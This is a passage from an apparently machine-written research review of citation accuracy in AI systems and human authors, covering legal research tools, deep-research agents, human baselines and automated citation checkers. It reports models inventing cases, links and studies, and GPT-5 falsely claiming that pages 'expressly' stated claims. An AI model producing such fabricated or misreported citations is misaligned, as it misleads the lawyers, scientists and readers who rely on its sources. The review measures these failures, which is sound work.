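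These are rates per answer and include false statements about the law, so they can't be compared with the share of citations that are invented. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* nevertheless lists the 17–33% among rates of fabricated citations. Many of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI credited a real case to Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge.

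The vendors' claims depended on a narrower definition of hallucination. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that searching the company's database reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues note that an executive at the company appeared to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations as hallucinations. By that definition the claim may have been close to the truth, though Westlaw's tool did invent a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

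The tools hallucinated often even on ordinary questions, including some from bar exam preparation, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the hallucination rates. Of the 202 questions, 22 contained a false premise and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, but the tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises. A bigger limitation is that the tools are now more than two years out of date, so the results are better evidence that retrieval alone didn't solve the problem than of how often current products fail.

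### Web addresses that lead nowhere

AI research reports usually cite web pages, so a reader can start by checking whether the links open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checked the links from ten systems on the same set of research questions and found that between 5% and 18% did not work. The researchers then searched for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy, and otherwise concluded that the page had once existed.

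Links from OpenAI's deep research agent failed 10.1% of the time, but about two-thirds of the failed links had once led to real pages, so only 3.5% of all its links were classed as invented. Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links (13.3%) and gave an average of 113 links per question. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4.1, had an archived copy, which suggests that the models generated those addresses instead of copying them from search results.

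Some of the 3–13% counted as invented are probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. Such gaps raise the measured rate of invention, but the researchers give the archive's incompleteness as one reason for calling their rates lower bounds.

The field also affects how often links fail. In a larger sample of 168,021 links from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.4% of links on business questions failed, compared with 11.4% on theology. Claude's failure rate varied the most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

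### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

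| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Even for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, 23% of claims were unsupported, nearly three times the 8% rate of major errors in medical articles. The comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences without their own link, although a human rater might have applied it only to the last one. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about, while raters in medicine could read the whole article and think it over. But if half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures were the judge's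 mistakes, its rate would still be about 12%. The other models would match the human rate only if most of their failures were the judge's mistakes.

More searching made the models' citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make. With a limit of two calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models had too much material to combine and mixed up which fact came from which page.

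*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes one such case. A report by a team of AI agents said that the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited source did not contain the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that the agent had read but did not cite. A claim that its cited source doesn't support can still be true, as this one may well be, but a reader who checks the link can't tell whether it is.

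Models have also misreported medical studies. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on drafting updates to cancer treatment guidelines. In the drafts on a rare lymphoma, Gemini reported 20 of 23 study results correctly and GPT 16 of 26. GPT also took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies. Both models tended to exaggerate, describing modest effects as "practice-changing".

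A model can give a correct answer and still cite unsound references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored above the average for senior trainees on an orthopedic exam, but it fabricated or misrepresented a third of the references in its explanations. These faulty references accompanied both right and wrong answers. The model may have produced the answer first and added citations afterward, as human authors sometimes do.

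Some systems cite real papers that have little to do with the subject. BizSage's developers, who had an interest in the result, found that about 40% of the valid references from a competing agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. An audit that checked only whether references exist would have given the same agent a nearly perfect score.

Asking an agent to revise a report can also damage it, even if its citations were sound. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested several research agents by asking them to revise their own reports. On average, OpenAI's agent lost seven supported claims and 11 citations. When Perplexity's agent had to review and revise its own reports, 68% of the new versions had no citations.

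## People and AI systems compared on the same task

Human error rates mostly come from published articles and AI error rates from tests, so comparing the rates can't show whether people or AI systems cite more accurately. Four studies offer a better comparison because they use the same questions or topics for both. AI systems did better than people on the main measure in three of them, but only one had raters check whether the cited sources supported the text.

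### Printed articles and first drafts

The 16.9% estimate for medicine describes edited articles, while most tests of models grade the first answer. If checks before publication remove a share *r* of the wrong quotations, then

error rate in drafts = error rate in print / (1 − *r*).

If checks before publication removed a third of the quotation errors, 25% of the quotations in authors' drafts would have been wrong. If they removed half, the figure would have been 34%. The surveys examined only published text, so they can't show which estimate is closer.

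Checking would improve AI drafts in the same way. But if authors and editors catch very few errors, comparing unchecked AI drafts with printed articles introduces little bias.

Authors choose what to write about, usually in their own field, while a model in a test has to answer whatever the testers ask. The human and AI rates also often include different kinds of error.

### What a fair comparison needs

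People and the AI system should answer the same questions with access to the same sources, and their work should be compared at the same stage, either as first drafts or as checked documents. Raters should apply one definition of an error without knowing who wrote what. Equal time is harder to arrange because a system may finish in minutes. A reasonable substitute is to give people as long as they would normally take and report the time they used.

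The result also depends on who the people are and why they took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Many researchers leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 49 reported a human baseline, but only one of these stated a time limit.

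A fair test also needs many citations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 8% and 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, each side would have to supply about

7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.04² ≈ 880

citations, and more if errors cluster. Nonexistent references are much rarer in human work. To show that an assistant invents fewer than one in 4,000, testers would need about 12,000 of its references without a single invention.

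### The four closest studies

Skarlinski and colleagues compared PaperQA2's articles on genes with Wikipedia's. The preprint *OpenScholar* (2024) compared answers from the literature-search system of the same name with those of doctoral students and postdocs. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared four products with lawyers in its report *VLAIR* (2025). In *CiteME* (2024), Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues asked people and models to identify the paper behind a missing citation.

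| Study | Task | People | AI | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Articles on 240 genes | 24.9% | 13.5% | Statements cited but unsupported (lower is better) |
| *OpenScholar* | 108 literature questions | 37%; 23% | 51% (small model); 70% (GPT-4o) | Share of comparisons in which experts preferred the answer |
| Vals AI | 200 legal questions | 69% | 74–78% | Accuracy, sources and presentation |
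| Press and colleagues | Missing citations in 130 excerpts | 69.7% | 4.2–18.5% from memory; 35.3% with search | Right paper found |

### Gene articles against Wikipedia

Of the four studies, only the one by Skarlinski and colleagues had people check statements against their cited sources. Four experts graded 375 statements, with the formatting removed and the references renumbered to hide whether each came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia. Of all statements, 13.5% of PaperQA2's and 24.9% of Wikipedia's had citations that did not support them. This gap understates PaperQA2's advantage, because Wikipedia more often gave no citation. Among statements that had a citation, 13.9% of PaperQA2's and 28.8% of Wikipedia's were unsupported.

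More than one expert graded 40 of the statements, and they disagreed on nine. Errors by the raters would tend to narrow the gap rather than create it, as long as they were equally likely for both sources. One grading rule may have hurt Wikipedia, since a link to a database counted as unsupported if readers had to search the database themselves. The researchers classed such cases as attribution problems, along with claims that another source in the article probably supported. The remaining errors were almost all statements that went beyond their sources or contradicted them:

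26 / 169 ≈ 15% for Wikipedia and 12 / 171 ≈ 7% for PaperQA2.

The bigger weakness is that the study compared PaperQA2 with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers did not know their articles would be used in a comparison, and they had no common deadline or set of sources. One editor may also have changed a sentence after another added its citation. But readers could correct Wikipedia's articles, while PaperQA2's were unedited output that took about eight minutes each. FutureHouse, a nonprofit, built PaperQA2 and designed the test, so it had an interest in the result. The study supports the claim that PaperQA2 matches Wikipedia on genes, which is a lower standard than matching scientists who write reviews.

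Skarlinski and colleagues' other test had 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. Its nine participants, all doctoral students or graduates, got 73.8% of the questions they attempted right, compared with 85.2% for PaperQA2. Their pay helps explain the difference. They received $3–6 for each question they completed and a bonus for each right answer, and lost nothing directly for a wrong one. Dividing the share of all questions answered correctly by the share of attempts that were correct shows how often each side attempted an answer:

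67.7 / 73.8 ≈ 92% for people and 66.0 / 85.2 ≈ 77% for PaperQA2.

The people had good reason to guess, and PaperQA2 declined more often. This could account for much of its lead.

The test also shows how easily a human baseline can become unreliable. In a later round, several people scored above 90% because websites had copied some of the questions from GitHub and people could find them through Google. The researchers excluded the affected answers. They had also asked people not to use AI, but could not enforce this.

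### Expert answers to literature questions

Twelve doctoral students and postdocs wrote the questions and answers for *OpenScholar*, taking an average of 56 minutes for each. Sixteen experts, 12 of whom had also written answers, then compared the human answers with the AI's, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. The AI answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, but length explains little of the result. For 50 questions, the researchers cut the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words, and the raters still preferred the AI answer or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full answers.

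The preferences are weak evidence about citation accuracy. Raters spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little to check many sources, and *OpenScholar* acknowledges that the raters may have judged the writing more than the citations. Raters gave citations as a key reason in 9% of the 59 explanations that the researchers read.

A program scored citation accuracy separately, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combined the share of statements with enough support and the share of citations that supported their statement. On the experts' 108 questions, the version with a small model scored 42.8 and the GPT-4o version scored 37.5. The GPT-4o version beat the experts more often when experts judged the answers, but its citations were less accurate.

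*Nature* published the study in February 2026. University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026) says in its headline that the system cites sources as accurately as human experts. The preprint's main results give citation scores for AI systems but not for the experts. The experts had to copy out the passage supporting each citation, so the program that scored the AI systems could also score their answers. If the experts scored no better than 43, either they cited very badly or, more likely, the program rejected many sound citations. According to the preprint, its scoring may be too strict because it judges each sentence alone, even when a citation in the next sentence covers it.

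OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' about 50–70% of the time, according to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, 2026), which adds that such systems cannot fully automate literature reviews. Researchers at the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2 built both OpenScholar and the benchmark. The work also led to a feature of Asta, Ai2's research tool (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

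The experts' motivation is hard to judge. The preprint gives their average pay as $35–40 "per person". This is probably an hourly rate, because as total pay for about nine answers each it would come to less than $5 an hour. If it was the total, the experts had little reason to do their best work. The study supports the claim that the AI's answers were as useful as the experts', but it is weak evidence about citations.

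### Legal research

For the Vals AI study, an American law firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research and gave them two weeks to answer the questions without generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools answered the same questions in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

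The lawyers scored lowest on all three measures. Their accuracy score was 71%, according to a Business Wire press release promoting Alexi, one of the products tested. The specialist tools scored 78–81% on accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost marks for omitting parts of the reference answer, and that they received fewer zeros than the AI products.

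The score for sources rewards citations that are relevant, valid and sufficient, but the report doesn't count how many were wrong or invented. An answer with four strong cases and one invented case might outscore an answer with one correct case, although a judge would much prefer the second. Vals AI removed links to the vendors' private databases to hide which product had written each answer, so the graders couldn't follow them.

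One of the report's most striking figures doesn't fit its totals. It says the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9. Together these would put AI

0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

ahead, but its actual lead was 5 to 9 points. The 31 points may come from a different calculation, such as using the best product on each question.

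Vals AI has at least one of the vendors as a customer, and it let vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors with poor results had more reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well AI performs. The scores don't cover Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool, both of which made frequent errors in the 2024 Stanford test. The report is good evidence that some products can match lawyers on short research questions, but it doesn't show whether they cite as accurately.

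### Finding a missing citation

Press and colleagues removed the citation from excerpts of machine-learning papers and asked for the title of the cited paper. Each excerpt had one right answer, so nobody had to judge the quality of a response. Twenty experts had up to two minutes per excerpt and took 38 seconds on average. They found 69.7% of the papers, about twice as many as the best AI system, a GPT-4o agent that could search for and read papers.

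The way the researchers chose the excerpts exaggerated this gap. They started with 254 and removed 124 that GPT-4o could answer from memory. On the full set, GPT-4o would have found up to

124 / 254 ≈ 49%

without any search. If the agent had also got those 124 right, its total would have been (124 + 0.353 × 130) / 254, or about 67%. People might have done better on the removed excerpts too, but the researchers didn't test them on those.

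A year later, the gap had almost closed, even on the filtered set. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent running on the open model DeepSeek-R1 found 68.1% of the papers, compared with 69.2% for people on all 130 excerpts. The agent's score varied by about six points between runs, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. The agent could also look up the text around an excerpt, which the people could not see, but removing this option lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

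In this comparison, AI matched people at finding computer-science papers under a short time limit. Choi and colleagues tested a version of their agent on 20 biomedical excerpts, and it found 28% of the papers, compared with 60% in computer science. They didn't test people on those excerpts. *ATTRICITE* (2026) reports 72.0% for the best model it tested, but on a different set of 299 citations, so the result doesn't show that AI has overtaken the people in CiteME. The task also leaves out much of what citing involves, such as reporting accurately what a paper says.

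### People working with AI

All four studies compare people against AI, but many authors will use an AI assistant and then check or change its work. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the focus on whether AI alone can outperform people. A citation study could include a third group, people using the assistant, and count the errors in their finished documents.

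The missing-citation results give a rough idea of what a person and an AI system could achieve together. If a person who finds 69% of the papers and an agent that finds 68% failed independently, at least one of them would find

1 − 0.31 × 0.32 ≈ 90%.

But people and AI tended to fail on the same excerpts. Choi and colleagues sorted the excerpts into four levels by how many AI systems got them right. People found 95.5% of the papers at the easiest level and 21.7% at the hardest. Repeating the calculation within each level lowers the combined figure to about 85%, which is still well above what either achieved alone. When the two disagreed, though, the person would have to work out which answer was right.

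## Who checks citations, and what the checks catch

The people who could catch citation errors miss most of them. Zhao and colleagues tracked nonexistent references from biology preprints to the journal versions and found that 85% remained after review and editing. In tests, automated checkers catch nearly all invented references if they can search open indexes. They are much worse at detecting when a real source does not support the claim, and they raise many false alarms.

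### Authors who copy references

In the early 2000s, two electrical engineers, Simkin and Roychowdhury, used misprints to estimate how many authors read the papers they cite. In *Read before you cite!*, they looked at about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Authors rarely make the same typing error independently, so most of the repeats probably came from people who copied the reference from another paper.

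Suppose that whoever first made each misprint had read the paper, and that everyone who repeated it had not. The share of readers would then be

different misprints / all misprints = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23.

The first person to make a misprint may also have been copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites it. With probability *R* the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. For *N* citations with *T* misprints, *D* of them different, the model gives

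*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*) = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255) ≈ 0.22.

Early authors had few misprints to copy, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original.

In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the method to twelve well-known papers, nearly all in physics. The simple ratio ranged from 12% to 58%. A simulation that assumed the same *R* for all twelve papers gave an *R* of 18%, and probably below 34%. From these results, they estimate that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

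Copying a reference doesn't prove that the author never read the paper. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a blog post, points out that a researcher may read a paper one day and look up its details somewhere else on another. Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation index that Simkin and Roychowdhury used, agreed, and warned in a 2007 mailing-list post, *A mathematical theory of citing*, that the index groups variants of a reference together, so different authors can seem to have made the same mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury had partly tested this by looking up 88 of the misprinted citations in the original articles, where 72 were printed exactly as in the index and the other 16 were correct.

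Quentin Burrell wrote in the same discussion that elementary arithmetic mistakes had led them to treat copying as the only explanation. He didn't specify the mistakes, but the first paper contains at least one. It puts the chance of two authors making the same one-digit error in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. Only 36 such errors are possible (four digits with nine wrong values each), so the chance is closer to one in 36. The later paper uses one in 50. At that rate, about four of 196 misprints would match a given misprint by chance, far fewer than 78, so copying remains the best explanation for the repeats.

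The 20% figure is less certain. According to ORI (2003), the newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity, a physicist who had studied citation statistics put the share of readers at 50%. The 20% figure also applies only to famous papers. In the model, authors are more likely to come across a little-cited paper directly, so about four in ten would have read a paper with ten citations. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* reports a similar pattern in a survey of thousands of authors, who knew the content of the papers they cited less well when those papers were famous.

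The misprints are better evidence that authors didn't check their references than that they didn't read the papers. An author could know the 1973 paper well and still repeat a wrong page number because they hadn't compared the reference with the original.

Authors now mostly copy their references from databases. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and found that 72.6% relied on Google Scholar's "Cite" button, while only 4.8% copied entries from other papers. These databases supply ready-made entries in BibTeX, a standard reference format, and 41.5% of respondents (39 of 94) said they pasted such entries without checking them. Of those who used AI tools, 17.3% said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

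A faulty entry can spread widely this way. The invalid reference that Xu and colleagues found in 16 papers refers to a real 2020 paper on a method called AugMix but gets the end of the title wrong. The researchers traced the error to OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button returns the wrong title.

The survey is small and relies on self-reports. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence, because 86.7% reported verifying citations. A questionnaire can't support their later statement that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at higher rates than those who did not.

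### Reviewers, editors and moderators

Peer reviewers seldom catch the citation errors that authors miss. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. The workload explains much of this. A paper may have 30 to 50 references, and Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check the 2,530 citations their program had flagged, roughly 160 per person.

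Many journals also edit papers after accepting them, correcting language, layout and references. Wager and Middleton's Cochrane review found few rigorous studies of this technical editing, though more intensive editing was associated with fewer errors in references. Many errors still reach print, and the median survey in the same review found them in 38% of references. Technical editors also tend to correct the reference without checking whether the source supports the claim. Baethge and Jergas note that the rate of quotation errors has not improved, although researchers have recommended remedies for decades.

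Zhao and colleagues measured more directly what journals remove. They took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and found the published versions in PubMed Central. After revision, peer review and editing, 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. The true removal rate may be somewhat higher. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the search missed, which a journal would rightly keep. The sample also includes only preprints that journals accepted, so it doesn't count invented references in papers they rejected.

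Zhao and colleagues also analyzed 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get past moderation. Combined with the 4.5 times higher rate in rejected manuscripts, this implies that those manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the nonexistent ones, if both figures describe the same period. Moderators therefore do better than chance without looking for invented references. If the same papers had to pass an equally strict moderator and then an equally strict journal,

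0.788 × 0.853 ≈ 0.67,

or two-thirds of the invented references, would reach print.

Baethge and Jergas advise editors, reviewers and readers to check a sample of quotations. This works well for common errors. If 8% of quotations are major errors and a reviewer checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

Checking a sample of references works poorly for rare errors. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up ten at random will miss it three times out of four. A journal that wants to catch invented references has to look up every reference, and a program is better suited to that than a reviewer.

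### Lawyers, opponents and clerks

Lawyers have long treated checking citations as a separate job, called cite-checking, which student editors and junior lawyers often do. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes it as checking both the form of a citation and whether the source supports the claim. Slips in old appeal briefs show that cite-checkers miss some errors, but not how many they catch.

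When the lawyer who files a brief doesn't check its citations, the work passes to the other side, the judge's clerks and finally the judge. Liu and colleagues cite several rulings in which courts say these people are badly placed to do it. Lawyers who have filed invented citations often blame a lack of time, and their opponents are no less busy. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. In the California appeal Clio describes, the other side missed the fabrications.

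Anyone can now do the first part of the check for free. According to Hicks, people can look up one citation at a time on the Free Law Project's lookup page, and developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

### Automated checks for existence

The best results for invented references come from programs that search several indexes and then compare what they find. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, describe one such system:

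1. It splits the reference into title, authors, year and identifiers.
2. It searches arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the closest real paper, and tries the web if those fail.
3. A language model compares the reference with that paper and scores the match from 0 to 10.
4. Scores of at least 7.25 count as exact and scores below 1.25 as fabricated. Anything in between is a real paper with wrong details.

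CiteCheck was tested on 792 physics references, some of which had been altered or replaced with invented ones. The results are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of wrong references caught) and precision (the share of flags that are right) and reach 100 only if both are perfect. CiteCheck scored 98.3 on invented references and 81.7 on real papers with wrong details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown a few worked examples, scored 86.9 on invented references from memory and 94.3 with web search, so adding search closed most of the gap with CiteCheck.

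The test was easier than real use in some ways. One language model wrote all the fabrications, and 85% of the original references led to arXiv, which is free and well indexed. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a benchmark that also includes fabricated citations people had reported in real papers, and criticizes many commercial checkers for being closed, so outsiders can't reproduce their results.

A third of the references in the CiteCheck test were invented, far more than in published papers. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, 270 of every 100,000 references would be invented. A checker that caught every invented reference and wrongly rejected only 0.5% of real ones would flag those 270 and about 500 real ones. Somebody would have to check all of the roughly 770 flagged references, but they make up less than 1% of the list.

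### Automated checks in legal briefs

LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues' test on old appeal briefs, was harder. It also included statements that language models had written about what cases decided. Some of the models tested worked as agents that could search for cases, read opinions and record which citations they had confirmed. Each run was limited to 30 steps.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
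|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed more errors, but about three-quarters of its flags were right. A law clerk who will check every flag might prefer GPT-5, but a busy lawyer who would stop reading after several false alarms might be better off with Claude Code.

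All but the smallest model caught more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. As an agent, GPT-5 also caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The paper's conclusion calls misrepresentation the hardest type for all systems, but GPT-5 did worst on wrong page numbers. The 83.2% may overstate GPT-5's ability to detect misrepresentation, because only 42 of the 300 model-written statements in the full dataset were correct, so a checker that tended to reject such statements would score well.

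### What paywalls and missing page numbers prevent

Some of the agents' mistakes came from gaps in the records they could search. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener search did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched for the case elsewhere first.

About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the official page numbers originally came from commercial publishers, and free copies often lack them. Without page numbers, a checker may be able to confirm that a case supports the claim but not that the lawyer cited the right page. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search.

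Canada shows that how easily people without lawyers can check a case is partly a policy choice. Its law societies fund CanLII, a free database of judgments from all Canadian courts, and a tribunal in Ontario described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge could not assume that someone without a lawyer could check so easily.

Paywalls also limit what a citation checker can verify. Titles and author names are mostly free to search, so a program can confirm without a subscription that a paper exists. But it needs the full text to judge whether the paper supports a detailed claim. A checker that has only the abstract may reject a sound citation because the evidence is in a table, or accept a bad one because the topic matches.

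### Automated checks for support

Verma tested how well a model checks citations when it already has the cited page. The test used about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from briefs. The model received a paragraph with one citation marked, and the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had substituted an unrelated case, a case cited elsewhere in the same document, or another page of the same case.

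Across 14 model configurations, recall was 93–100% for unrelated cases. In court opinions, it was 74–93% for cases from the same document and 37–61% for wrong pages. Recall for wrong pages was higher in briefs, at 52–83%. Verma suggests that wrong pages stand out more in briefs because briefs make narrower claims, but did not test this.

In one example, the citation was for a rule that courts must read statements in context. Verma had replaced the correct page with one about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted it and quoted a sentence about context that was not on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 said the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something it did not. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation would find it convincing.

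These results show that better access to page numbers would help but not be enough. GPT-5 caught 53% of wrong page numbers in Liu and colleagues' test, where it had to find the page itself, and 77% in Verma's briefs, where the page was in the prompt. The tests differ in other ways, so the gap only roughly indicates how much access helps. In court opinions, GPT-5 missed 44% of the errors even though it was given the page.

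Verma's test may understate how well the models check citations. A neighboring page of the same case may support the claim by chance, and legal analysts who checked 23 citations from each set agreed with the intended answer 84–88% of the time, so some of the models' apparent misses were probably right. Verma also assumed that the original citations were correct, but some lawyers and judges will have cited the wrong page, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors. Finally, a wrong page is a subtler mistake than many misreported sources, which are further off topic, and models would probably catch more of those.

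In medicine, Baethge and Jergas suggest that editors and reviewers use AI to help check references, but they give no figures for how well it detects quotation errors. Its results would have to match the judgments of human raters, who often disagree with one another about minor errors.

### Checking a thousand citations

False alarms matter most when errors are uncommon. Take 1,000 citations of which 80 are wrong, the rate of major errors in medicine, and a checker with 60% recall that wrongly flags 13% of correct citations. Those are roughly the rates of GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning on wrong pages in court opinions. It would flag

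0.60 × 80 = 48 wrong citations and 0.13 × 920 ≈ 120 correct ones,

or 168 in all, of which 29% are truly wrong. It would miss the other 32.

A person who read the 168 flagged sources would expect to find 48 errors, compared with about 13 in 168 sources chosen at random. If that person judged every flag correctly and fixed the errors, the share of wrong citations would fall from 8% to 3.2%, well below the rate in medical journals.

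Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. Applied to the same 1,000 citations, the results for two models would be:

| Checker | Citations flagged | Truly wrong | Share of flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 168 | 48 | 29% | 32 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 238 | 59 | 25% | 21 |
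| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 29 | 44% | 51 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 88 | 41 | 47% | 39 |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more likely to flag any citation, without making them better at telling good ones from bad. That fits GPT-5.4, whose false alarms rose from 120 to about 179, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which found 12 more errors while raising about nine more false alarms. Claude would still miss nearly half of the errors, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a citation is sound.

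The legal rates may not apply to medicine, but the same arithmetic does. Even a checker that caught all 80 errors would be right in only 40% of its flags if it also flagged 13% of correct citations. For a journal or law firm with limited time, reducing false alarms may matter more than catching a few more errors.

### Checking by habit

People and models both check less than they could. Among Xu and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% called invented citations a major problem or a crisis, and 91.5% said that authors are mainly responsible for accuracy. Yet many of them paste entries unchecked. When they come across a suspicious reference, 44.4% either ignore it or look into it without reporting it.

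Verma found a similar gap in models. Most of the wrong-page citations included a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were not on the page. The page was in the prompt, and searching it for a phrase is trivial for a computer. When the prompt told GPT-5 to look for the quoted words, it caught 69% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 56%.

Telling an AI model to check citations does not guarantee that it will finish checking them. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of runs, and more than a third of the errors it missed were in citations it had not finished checking. In other runs, it stopped early or repeated a search that had already failed. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, each with about three or four citations. At that rate, the longest brief in their collection would take more than 4,000 steps.

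A developer can avoid some of this by having an ordinary program do the routine checks instead of the model. The program would look up every entry in the reference list (including its retraction status), search the cited text for each quotation, and report what it could not find. Rao and Callison-Burch got fewer errors from models when a separate program fetched the records. Xu and colleagues recommend that tools show "not found" when a search fails instead of filling in the missing details. The model would then judge whether the source supports the claim, which is harder, and a person could concentrate on the citations the model flagged and a sample of those it passed.

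## Rules now in force and what the baselines imply for them

Archives, conferences and courts leave it to whoever submits a document to check its citations and quotations. Their rules all include penalties for citing works that do not exist. Courts also punish lawyers who misreport real cases, but scholarly venues seldom act on misreporting. No rule sets an acceptable error rate for an AI assistant. Human error rates can be used to set limits for some types of error, though developers need large tests to show that an assistant meets them.

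### arXiv

In May 2026 arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year if it found "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. That evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover notes from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education reported Dietterich as saying that suspended authors would then have to get each new paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. But in July Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition only in some cases and typically lifts it after three papers.

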